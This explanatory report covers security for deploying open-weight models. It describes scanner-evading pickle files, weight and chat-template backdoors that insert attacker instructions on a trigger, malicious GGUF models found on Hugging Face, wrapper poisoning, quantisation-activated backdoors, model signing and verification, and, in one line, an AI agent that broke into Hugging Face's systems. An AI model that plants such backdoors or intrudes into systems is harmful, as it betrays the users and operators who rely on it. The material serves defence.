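The researchers built their 3,000 malicious files from only three techniques, which they had designed to evade scanners, so the table mostly shows which technique gets past which tool. It does not show that a third or all of the malicious files on a hub would get through. PickleScan raised no false alarms partly because the researchers had checked the harmless models against Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan when selecting them.

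The restricted mode did better than its 32 percent miss rate suggests. For two of the techniques, it stopped every file. All 961 misses involved a technique that puts malicious code behind the name of a permitted function, which works only if the victim has already installed a doctored package. A company that controls its packages as well as its models would block that route. The restricted mode also rejected all 57 files from an earlier attack that misused functions in popular libraries, while PickleScan caught only seven of them.

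Scanners on the hubs did little better. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded examples to Hugging Face, the file with the disguised function passed all five scanners, and only one scanner flagged the other two techniques. Of the other hubs, ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG's scanner never examined the upload.

Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). This helps when one scanner detects an attack that the others miss. But in the same study's tests, the hub's PickleScan flagged a malicious pickle file under some file extensions and labelled the same file "not a pickle" under others. A reassuring label can therefore mean that the scanner never analysed the contents.

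### Weights that change the model's behaviour

An attacker can change what a model does while leaving its file well formed. Usually, the attacker trains the model further on examples that pair a trigger, such as a certain phrase, with the behaviour they want. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on such backdoors, including Virtual Prompt Injection, in which the altered model responds to the trigger as if the attacker's instructions had come before the user's text. A backdoored copy of the assistant's model could recommend renewing every contract with one supplier and answer normally about other suppliers.

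The tensors in a safetensors file with altered weights still have the right names and shapes, so the loader accepts them. A scanner that searches for dangerous instructions finds none because the weights are only numbers.

Testing helps only if the tests include the trigger. If one in 100,000 ordinary questions contains it, 1,000 randomly chosen test questions have about a 1 percent chance of including it. Comparing the file's digest with the developer's is far more reliable, but it works only for exact copies of the developer's release. A quantised copy has a different digest even if nobody has tampered with it.

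### Templates and tokenisers

The chat template is a small program that runs before every reply and arranges messages into the format the model expects. GGUF, the file format used by about 90 percent of quantised models on Hugging Face, stores this template in the same file as the weights.

Fogel and colleagues tested what happens if an attacker changes only the template. Let m be the conversation, T the original template and p the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

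```
T′(m) = p followed by T(m)   if the user's latest message contains the trigger
T′(m) = T(m)                 otherwise
```

When the trigger is present, the altered template puts the attacker's instruction first, before the company's system prompt. Otherwise, the model receives the same text as before. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

The researchers tried this on 18 open-weight models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. They ran 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90 percent with the original template and no trigger. It fell to 15 percent with the altered template and the trigger, and barely changed in the other two conditions. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father wanted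 his son to become a doctor, when he wanted him to become a priest.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on models that use tools, the altered template achieved the attacker's goal in 61 percent of triggered tasks with Mistral-8B, 69 percent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its lower figure is not evidence that it recognised the attack. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and completed the purchase normally each time.

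Defences against prompt injection did not help much. Most of them inspect questions, web pages and documents, but the template adds its text inside the program that runs the model. On another benchmark, one defence cut the success rate of attacks on Mistral from 83 to 36 percent, but the agent then failed all of its ordinary tasks. The tests do not show how often the attack would succeed in daily use, because the researchers supplied the trigger themselves. An attacker would have to guess a phrase the victim is likely to type.

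Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files. They check for malware and unsafe loading instructions, but the altered template contains only ordinary template commands. For the same reason, running templates in a sandbox, cut off from the operating system, does not prevent the attack.

Fogel and colleagues propose comparing a downloaded template line by line with the one the model's developer published. They consider this impractical for a whole hub because many people customise templates for good reasons. A company that uses one or two models can easily do it and have an engineer read any differences. Automatic searches for suspicious patterns would have caught the researchers' own templates, but an attacker could disguise the trigger.

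An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by altering its tokeniser, even if the weights are stored in a safe format. The tokeniser converts pieces of text into numbers and the model's output back into text. Suppose "permitted" and "prohibited" are single tokens and an attacker swaps their numbers. The model would then treat a permitted action as prohibited. If it quoted a contract, the tokeniser would swap the words back, so the quotation would look correct even though the reasoning was wrong.

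### Cases on public hubs

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models with a combined 2,428 downloads. Two of them, from an account called Mir2k, carried a Windows remote-control program after the last tensor, where software that runs GGUF files does not read. On the day of the scan, the account changed both models' templates so that each answer would begin with a command for the user to copy. Running the command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

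According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies downloaded before that day contained the program but not the altered template. A user who tested an early copy would have seen normal answers.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When a user typed "What is", the models' templates added a fake system instruction for coding agents to download and run a script. This is close to what Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. Düzgün's download count does not measure how many people ran the models or became infected. The total of five models is a minimum, because a scan finds only the patterns it looks for.

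Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, another source of models. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it by comparing the digest in Ollama's manifest with the one Düzgün had published. Removing a model from one hub does not remove it from others or from users' disks.

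Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reported on a mass of fakes on Hugging Face, including imitations of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. A company also cannot assume that the hub itself is secure. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the hub's systems in July.

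Attackers can also exploit abandoned account names. Programs usually fetch a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. If an owner deletes the account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, the new owner can publish a different model at the old address. An unchanged build script would then download the new owner's files. The company can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the model, or by requesting an exact revision through an identifier computed from its contents.

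### Conjunctive poisoning and partial signing

The application code around a model, often called a wrapper, can change an answer after the model has produced it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, tests an attack that splits the conditions for such a change between the wrapper and a configuration file, so someone who inspects only one of them may find nothing suspicious.

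The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and stores two digests in the configuration file. One is an HMAC, a digest that nobody can compute without a secret key. When the application runs, the wrapper makes two checks:

```
gate opens if   HMAC(k, marker) = a   and   SHA-256(N(W)) = h
```

Here k is the secret key, W is the wrapper's text, and a and h are the stored digests. The function N removes comments and standardises spacing, so cosmetic edits do not make the checks fail. The wrapper alters the answer if both checks succeed and otherwise passes it on unchanged.

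The study tested 15 models on seven datasets covering classification, reasoning and images. The models included small open-weight ones such as Llama-3.2-3B and hosted ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For safety, the wrapper only added a harmless banner or label. The gate opened every time both conditions held, as expected, because the checks do not involve the model. The success rates in the table measure how often the change was still visible in the final output, not how often the gate opened.

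| Defence | What it examines | Success rate across the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90–100% |
| Metadata inspection | Configuration file | 71–80% |
| Wrapper scanner | Wrapper text | 69–78% |
| PromptShield | Prompts and answers | 66–76% |
| Partial signing | Weights, containers or packages | 73–82% |
| Signing the whole release | Every file, including wrapper and configuration | Not measured; the check should fail before the wrapper runs |

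Partial signing failed because the attacker altered the wrapper, which the signature did not cover, and left the signed weights unchanged, so their signature was still valid. If the original publisher signs the whole release and the server checks the signature before use, any change to the wrapper or the configuration file makes verification fail.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Success was lower with partial signing for every model, even though checking a signature on untouched weights cannot hide a banner, and the study does not convincingly explain the difference. The rate for metadata inspection is exactly two percentage points above the rate for the wrapper scanner in all 15 cases, which would be very unlikely if the two were measured separately. The argument for signing the whole release does not depend on these numbers, because it follows from which files each signature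 covers.

The attack is also less practical than it first appears, because the secret key is not in the published files and someone has to supply it wherever the application runs. An attacker who can get a company to run a malicious wrapper could use a simpler one that needs no key. Signing everything helps only if the company rejects signatures from anyone but the legitimate publisher.

For wrappers that people can still edit after release, the study proposes a runtime check that compares the wrapper's digest with a trusted one, blocks the wrapper if they differ, and records which wrapper produced each answer. In the study's own test, the check stopped the attack and added less than 0.5 percent to response time. It would not help if the trusted copy were already malicious.

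### What a clean scan establishes

A clean scan shows only that one tool, on the day it ran, found none of the patterns it looks for in the parts of the file it read. It can rule out known malware and many unsafe loading instructions, but not backdoors in the weights, a malicious template or the possibility that the server will later load a different file. HiddenLayer, a company that sells a model scanner and helped to develop a format for signing models, recommends both scanning and signing. It cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which malicious code went undetected for months partly because it carried a valid signature.

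More sensitive scanners would not fully solve the problem, because malicious models are rare. If Düzgün's five were the only malicious models on Hugging Face, a scanner that caught them all but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless repositories would raise about 3,300 alarms, nearly all false. A hub may have to let some malicious models through to keep the number of alarms manageable. The company has only a few models to check, so it can be stricter. It can refuse pickle files and remote code, read the template and configuration, and record the digest of every file it approves. Any later change to the folder would then require a new review, even if the scanner found no problem.

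## Signing and verifying a model

The digests that the company recorded when it approved its model folder will expose any later change, but they do not show whether the folder matched the developer's release when it arrived. To check that, the company needs the developer's signature. Suppose it downloads the full-precision model that the developer published. A quantised copy would need its own signature, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines.

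### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one OMS signature covers the weights, configuration files, tokeniser and any other files in the release. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the signing tool makes it:

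1. The tool computes a digest for each file. It can also divide a very large file into pieces and hash them separately.
2. It writes every file's path and digest into a manifest with a standard order and layout, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard structure for claims about files, and signs the statement. The statement and the signature go into one envelope.
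4. It adds whatever a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a separate file called a Sigstore bundle. The bundle sits beside the model, whose own files stay as they were.

```
model.sig (Sigstore bundle)
    certificate or public key, and log entry if there is one
    envelope
        signature
        statement
            config.json          digest
            tokenizer.json       digest
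            model.safetensors    digest
```

If the developer signed each file separately, somebody could combine the current weights with last year's tokeniser, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over the whole list of files prevents this. The list also lets users check only the files they need, which CoSAI considers useful when a hub offers the same weights as both safetensors and pickle. The company could skip the pickle file, but it would still have to check the configuration, tokeniser and chat template to avoid the same weakness as partial signing.

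The tool ignores Git's version-control files by default, and users can exclude other paths. A model server should not load files from an excluded path, because the signature does not cover them.

### Keyless signing step by step

OMS works with several kinds of key, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every training pipeline. It has four steps:

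1. **Identity token.** The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a token that names them. An automated job gets its token from the platform it runs on. For a job on GitHub, the name includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch.
2. **Certificate.** The signing tool generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the name for a few minutes.
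3. **Signature.** The tool signs the statement with the private key, which it will never need again.
4. **Log entry.** Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature and certificate. It returns a timestamp and an inclusion proof, with which anyone can confirm that the entry is in the log.

The certificate expires long before most people download the model. A verifier therefore checks whether the certificate was valid at the time recorded in the log entry, so the signature remains usable for years.

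Sigstore's announcement also presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. An insider who controls the right account or build job can still sign a model, but the company will see the signature if it monitors the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signing tool's documentation, advises this monitoring.

The log does not record where a file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file hosted on two registries has the same signature on both, and treats this as a gap in software security. CoSAI considers this an advantage for models, because users can download from any hub and still detect whether the hub altered the files.

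### What the verifier checks

Before the company's server loads the model, a verifier should make six checks:

1. The certificate names the expected signer and the expected identity provider.
2. The certificate comes from an authority that the company trusts, and it was valid at the time of signing.
3. The inclusion proof shows that the signature is in the log.
4. The public key in the certificate verifies the signature on the statement.
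5. The digests of the files on disk match those in the statement, with no file missing or added.
6. The model meets the company's other rules, such as a ban on pickle files.

Check 1 needs the provider as well as the name because a careless provider might let a stranger register the developer's e-mail address. Checks 2 and 3 differ for a stored key, which may have neither a certificate nor a log entry.

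Here is an example with three files. The digests are invented and shortened.

```
File                 Size      Digest in manifest    Digest on disk
config.json          1 KB      4c1f09ae              4c1f09ae
tokenizer.json       9 MB      b7d2e630              b7d2e630
model.safetensors    16 GB     91a85c7d              e0376bf4
```

If an attacker changes one of the 16 billion bytes in the weights, the new digest is completely different from the old one, so check 5 fails. The attacker can then write the new digest into the manifest, but the developer's signature does not match the altered manifest, so check 4 fails. The attacker's last option is to sign the altered manifest with their own account.

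| The attacker changes | Files match manifest | Signature is valid | Signer is the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| The weights and the manifest | Yes | No | Yes |
| The weights, the manifest and the signature | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the attacker has a genuine certificate and a genuine log entry, because Sigstore issues certificates to anyone who can log in. Only the signer's identity reveals the attack. A verifier that checked only that the signature was valid would load the altered weights, so the signing tool requires users to supply an identity for verification instead of providing a default.

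IBM's *Signature verification* gives the exact values to check for its Granite models: an IBM e-mail address and the web address of IBM's own identity provider. A company deploying these models should copy such values from a source that an intruder at the model hub could not change, and store them in its own configuration. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's own services. An intruder who controlled all of those services could replace all three files, so keeping one trusted copy of the certificate is safer than fetching it each time.

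The verifier is itself a Python package, and an altered version could report success for any model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* therefore recommends checking the package's digest during installation.

### Stored keys and certificates

A developer can also sign with a private key that it keeps for years. The verifier then needs a trusted copy of the public key, since anyone can put their own key into a bundle. If the signer has a certificate from a public or company authority, the verifier needs to know only the authority and the signer's name.

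| | Stored key | Stored key with certificate | Keyless |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | Private key | Private key | Account or build job |
| What the verifier must know | Public key | Authority and signer's name | Signer's name, identity provider and Sigstore's own keys |
| After a theft | Every verifier must stop accepting the key | Authority revokes the certificate; verifiers must check for this | Owner regains the account, then finds and rejects the false signatures |
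| Public record of signatures | None by default | None by default | Transparency log |

Keyless signing removes the long-lived key that a thief could copy, but an attacker who takes over the account or build job can sign while they have access. A hardware device gives stored keys similar protection by signing internally and not releasing the key, although an intruder on a connected computer might still get it to sign. The tool supports such devices through the standard PKCS #11 interface.

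The public log also reveals who signed and when. A company that signs unreleased models may prefer its own certificate authority or a private installation of Sigstore, and OMS supports both.

Keyless signing from a build job seems the better choice for a public release, because the signing identity can show which workflow signed the model and the developer has no key to store. The advantage is smaller for a company that already runs a well-protected certificate authority.

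### The cost of hashing

Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but the verifier must also read and hash every byte of the model. At 2 gigabytes per second, this takes 8 seconds for the company's 16-gigabyte model and 500 seconds for a 1-terabyte model. Hashing separate pieces on eight processor cores could reduce the 500 seconds to about 63 if the storage delivered 16 gigabytes per second. For the company, an 8-second delay is too short to justify skipping the check, but the delay matters more to a provider that has to start many servers quickly when demand rises.

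Some hash functions are much slower. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. That is about 0.33 gigabytes per second, so 1 terabyte would take 50 minutes.

Their system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. An ordinary hash function works through a file from beginning to end, which leaves most of a GPU idle. Sentry uses a Merkle tree, which hashes blocks separately and then combines the digests in pairs until one remains:

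```
digest = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )     where h1 = H(block 1), and so on
```

The fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest figure was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a hash function that runs slowly on CPUs. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so the gain with that function was only 1.1 to 30 times across versions and models on the same GPU. On a data-centre GPU, the SHA-256 gain reached 52 times for GPT2-XL. The fastest version needed just 54 megabytes of extra memory for that model.

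Gan and Ghodsi measured these results on models no larger than GPT2-XL, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. A Merkle digest also differs from the ordinary digest of the same data, so the developer would have to sign with a compatible tool. Sentry's model check covers the weights, so the tokeniser and the chat template would need a separate check. Those files are small enough for an ordinary processor to hash almost instantly.

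Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system built around Intel hardware. They write that it cuts verification of a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but their own figures suggest a smaller gain. They estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 100 gigabytes would take 36 to 72 seconds. Moving the model to the GPU would itself take about 3 seconds over the 32-gigabyte-per-second connection they describe, so hashing could become roughly 10 to 25 times faster at best. Slow storage would reduce the gain further.

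### When to verify

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) want a model to be checked each time someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for an application or uses it to make another model. CoSAI recommends verifying the model immediately after download and ideally again just before the server loads the weights from disk. The second check is meant to catch changes made on the company's own disk.

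Even a check at loading can leave a gap:

```
09:00:00    verifier reads the file; all digests match
09:00:08    verifier reports success
09:00:09    attacker replaces the file
09:00:10    server reads the file again and loads it
```

An attacker may be able to replace a model file after it is checked but before it is loaded. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A published code example by Spoczynski and Melara has this weakness, although closing such gaps is one of their aims. Its loader opens the model file once to hash it and again to load it. A safer loader would read the file into memory once, then hash those bytes and build the model from them. Alternatively, the verifier could put approved files where neither the server nor ordinary employees can write.

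Some operators save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, which is safe only if nobody can change the file after that check. Verifying a model when it loads also cannot detect changes an attacker later makes to the weights in the server's memory. Spoczynski and Melara propose to address this with hardware that isolates the model while it runs, but part of their design depends on Intel features that they describe as still to come.

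Many companies run their model servers on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers across many machines. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that developers sign models, but that enforcing signature checks when servers download them is still manual work. The closest tool to an automatic check is a Sigstore add-on that Red Hat includes in one of its products. It adds a verification step before the model server starts, for any group of containers that carries a certain label. If an engineer forgets the label, the server starts without checking the model. A company could prevent this by refusing to start any model server without the label. It should also stop the server from starting when a check fails, since a warning in a log would not keep an altered model from loading.

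### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose the developer releases version 2 of the model because version 1 follows planted instructions too readily. In a rollback attack, an attacker who can write to the company's disk replaces the version 2 folder and bundle with those of version 1. The files match the manifest, the signature is valid, and the signer is the expected one, so the server loads the weaker model.

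A sample Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's documentation has the version tag "bf16-tool-calling-fix". An attacker who rolled the model back to an earlier version could presumably bring back whatever fault the fix removed.

A signature over file names and digests does not show which version is current. The Sigstore documentation leaves model-card details, which could include a version number, for future releases of the tool. The company can protect itself by recording the digest of the manifest it has approved and requiring both that digest and the expected signature. This also stops an attacker from substituting a different model by the same developer. However, somebody must update the record with every new release. The record needs as much protection as the model, because an attacker who can change it can choose which signed version the server loads.

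A rule that rejects old signatures would be easier to maintain, but it would eventually reject a model that was still good, and it would accept a recently signed faulty version. Software updaters often use signed version lists that expire, so that an attacker cannot keep presenting an old list as the latest one. A model developer could publish such a list, and the server could refuse any version below the one it last accepted.

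### Safety, training data and hosted models

If the training data contained poisoned documents that the developer never noticed, the developer would sign the resulting model in good faith, and every check would succeed. A model that gives dangerous advice or follows planted instructions could pass in the same way. The signature identifies who released the model, which helps only if the company has some other reason to trust that developer's training and testing. The SolarWinds attack showed that even a malicious release can carry a valid signature.

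Similarly, signing a claim about training data or test scores doesn't make it true, though it prevents the developer from plausibly denying having made it. CoSAI expects consumers to trust a signer less if one of its claims turns out to be false, so this defence works only after somebody has discovered the falsehood.

The assistant also sends its harder questions to hosted models, whose weights the company never receives. The company therefore has no files to hash and must trust the provider to run the model it advertises. Sharif writes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system yet signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version and its training data. The draft proposes a way to do so, but it is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard.

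### Adoption by late 2026

Among the large catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC Catalog has gone furthest in signing models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, and signed versions carry a badge. It uses a conventional certificate instead of keyless signing. NVIDIA also signs its copy of Meta's Llama itself, so the signature authenticates the files NVIDIA published but does not directly authenticate Meta's original release.

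According to NVIDIA, signing takes place just before publication. CoSAI proposes adding another signature at the end of training. NVIDIA's software automatically compares downloaded files with internal checksums, but users must verify the signature themselves by finding the right version, downloading the signature and certificate, and running the verification tool.

IBM offers keyless signatures for Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of possible breaking changes. Red Hat documents how its customers can use its signing product to verify Granite models. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the company also uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts.

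OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This spares developers almost all the work of signing and helps users tell Meta's account from an imitation. However, the signature proves only who uploaded the files, and an intruder who controlled the hub's identity system might be able to sign as any user. OpenSSF presents the work as an experiment and a blueprint for other hubs. Publishers on open hubs generally rarely sign a whole release, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*.

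CoSAI divides the adoption of model signing into three levels. At the first, a signature ties the model's files to their producer. At the second, linked signatures show which earlier models and other components went into the model. At the third, signed records of how the producer made the model feed into automatic rules about what may run. NVIDIA's signatures put it at least at the first level.

Government guidance recommends signing without prescribing a format. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners advised developers to share hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and its partners advised organisations deploying AI to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each artefact came from and that nobody had altered it.

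The company can sign the model itself even if the developer does not yet do so. After reviewing the folder, it can sign the approved copy from its own build job and set its servers to accept only signatures made with that job's identity. The signature would then protect the folder whenever it moves between the company's disks, build system and servers.

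## Why a signature on the original weights does not cover a quantised copy

Suppose the company's engineers want to use a 4-gigabyte quantised copy that a volunteer has posted on Hugging Face instead of the 16-gigabyte model that the developer signed. Quantisation changes the weights, so the copy has a different digest and the engineers cannot verify it with the developer's signature.

Comparing copies from several publishers does not help much in detecting tampering. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. In 738 cases, different publishers had quantised the same model in the same nominal format, and in 724 of these (98 percent) their copies had no identical files. Most of these differences are presumably innocent,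 so a mismatch between two copies is not evidence of tampering.

### What determines the bytes of a quantised file

The most widely used GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks. As Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, explain, the 4-bit version puts 32 weights in a block and chooses a scale and a minimum for each block. It then replaces every weight x with a whole number q between 0 and 15:

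```
q = round((x − minimum) / scale)      stored in 4 bits
x ≈ q × scale + minimum               recovered when the model runs
```

With a minimum of −0.08 and a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.0234 is stored as 10 and decodes to 0.02. With a scale of 0.0098, it is stored as 11 and decodes to about 0.028. The software tries several scales per block and keeps the one with the smallest error, so a tiny rounding difference can change which scale it keeps and therefore the stored numbers.

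In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, published in October 2026, Liu and Tsai divide the inputs to this process into five groups:

| Input | Contents |
|---|---|
| Weights (W) | Full-precision file, usually the quantiser's own 16-bit conversion of the developer's release |
| Recipe (θ) | Number format of each tensor; some tensors keep a higher precision |
| Calibration data (C) | An importance matrix, computed by running the model on sample text, which tells the search where accuracy matters most |
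| Environment (E) | Software release, compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings |
| Non-weight components (M) | Tokeniser, chat template and metadata |

If the volunteer who made the quantised copy signs it, the company can confirm that it came from the volunteer, but a volunteer who had planted a backdoor could also produce a valid signature. To verify that the copy was made from the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and get the same digest. Software engineers already do this kind of check with ordinary programs. Liu and Tsai note that independent rebuilds give identical bytes for over 96 percent of packages in a release of Debian, a version of Linux.

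The company could avoid relying on the volunteer's copy by verifying the original weights and quantising them on its own servers, or by choosing a developer that publishes quantised copies itself. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, holds an automated pipeline that converts, tests and publishes quantised Granite models.

### How many popular copies a third party could check

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no model weights. For one file in each of the remaining 198, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed every input needed to reproduce it bit for bit. No file passed this check, so the Independent Verifiability Rate, their name for the share of files that pass, was 0 out of 198.

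The zero is partly a consequence of the test, because GGUF has no field for the build environment and so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their repositories. They found 19 that named the software release, but none that gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that later turned out to matter. The original weights and any calibration file were publicly available for up to 148 of the 198. A verifier can also guess the environment, which worked for at least three of the files, so the share of copies that somebody could reproduce is above zero, though nobody has measured it.

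Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models, all from one publisher that discloses more than most. Using only the release, calibration file and format named on the model cards, which omitted two settings, they reproduced one of the eight.

One was the quantisation recipe. A model card might list "Q4_K_M", a standard 4-bit preset, even though the publisher had kept certain tensors at higher precision. A verifier can read the actual recipe from the header of the published file. The other was floating-point contraction, a compiler option that computes a × b + c with one rounding step instead of two. The table shows how many of the 335 tensors in the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B matched.

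| Build | Card's information only | With the publisher's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ARM processor, default settings | 140 | 193 |
| ARM processor, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 processor (contraction already off) | 260 | 335 |

With both settings right, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on x86 and five on ARM. The two extra failures on ARM were harmless because the differing bytes represented the same numbers. The eighth file came from an older release whose code adapts to the processor it is compiled on. None of their six builds reproduced it, and the best matched only 170 of 339 tensors.

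They could not recreate the calibration file either. They ran the same model on the same sample text, but none of the 186 sets of importance values matched exactly. The median difference was about 0.005 percent, yet the recomputed file changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a copy must therefore release the calibration file itself.

The arithmetic problem looks much easier to fix. In the one model tested, turning contraction off raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within measurement error. A proposal to turn it off by default in llama.cpp, the main software for GGUF models, was still open in September 2026.

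### Why small differences are not safe to ignore

If exact reproduction fails, a verifier might accept a copy that is close enough to its own. Liu and Tsai tested whether this check would catch tampering. Honest builds with different settings changed 0.22 percent of the weights in a 4-bit model, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the tensor's weights. Moving a stored number up or down by one typically changed a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much, so they counted the weights that had changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

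This count detected scattered edits above a detection floor, the smallest share of altered weights that the verifier could reliably distinguish from honest variation. The floor was 0.02 percent when the verifier knew which two environments to compare, and about 0.2 percent when it had to allow for several. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide roughly 2 million scattered edits below the higher floor. A second check, on the largest single change, caught attackers who made a few big edits instead.

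Neither check caught a targeted edit. A language model chooses its next token by scoring each candidate, using a row of weights that belongs to that token. Liu and Tsai made many small changes to one row, all raising the score. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", although no weight had changed by more than the threshold. The edit worked on two prompts and failed on a third, so it is not a dependable attack as it stands. But it shows that a copy can be very close to the original by these measures and still give a different answer, which only an exact match rules out.

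### A signed manifest of inputs

Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser sign a list of everything that went into the copy:

```
original weights           digest
recipe                     format of every tensor
calibration file           digest
environment                software release, processor type, build settings
tokeniser and template     digests
```

Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantisation, compare digests and publish signed results in a transparency log. The company could then look up the results instead of repeating the quantisation itself. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy, provided that honest builds always give the same bytes. The company would still have to decide whose reports to believe, because a dishonest quantiser could falsely report matches under other names. Anyone who doubted a report could check it by repeating the computation.

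Checking a random sample of the file would be cheaper, but it works badly against small edits. If m of N blocks are altered and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching the tampering is

```
P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The 7-billion-weight model in their example has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. With 100 altered blocks, a verifier needs to check about 810,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding one. With a single altered block, it needs to check 95 percent of the file.

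### Attacks that an exact match would miss

Rebuilding a copy shows that the quantiser followed the stated procedure, but the inputs may still be malicious. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantisation. They trained the model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour away at full precision while keeping most weights within ranges likely to round to the same stored numbers as before. An honest volunteer who quantises such a model restores the misbehaviour without knowing it.

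The attack worked on three models and nine GGUF formats. Quantisation changed results by up to 88.7 percentage points in tests for insecure code and 85 points in tests for chosen content inserted into answers. Liu and Tsai did not get a working attack from the published code in a preliminary run on a small model, which is weak evidence that the attack takes some skill. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops the same idea for simpler formats that users apply themselves, so quantising in-house does not remove the threat. The company needs to run its safety tests on the quantised copy, because tests on the original could miss the behaviour.

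A rebuilder would also reproduce a malicious chat template or the effects of a calibration file chosen to do harm. The manifest records which template and calibration file the quantiser used, but the company has to inspect them separately.

A quantised copy may not work even if nobody has tampered with it. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports a test of 327 files, most of them from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven official files did not work, and none of the five that the researcher rebuilt was corrupted.

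### The draft IETF standard

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights, the quantised copy and the deployment to each answer. It covers much more than Liu and Tsai's manifest, but its quantisation record is less useful to someone who wants to repeat the quantisation.

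| | Sharif's draft | Liu and Tsai's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Digest and signature | Digest |
| Recipe | Name of the method | Format of every tensor |
| Calibration file | Not required | Digest |
| Environment | Name and digest of the quantising software | Release, processor type and build settings |
| Main check | Signatures and error limits for each layer | Exact reproduction |

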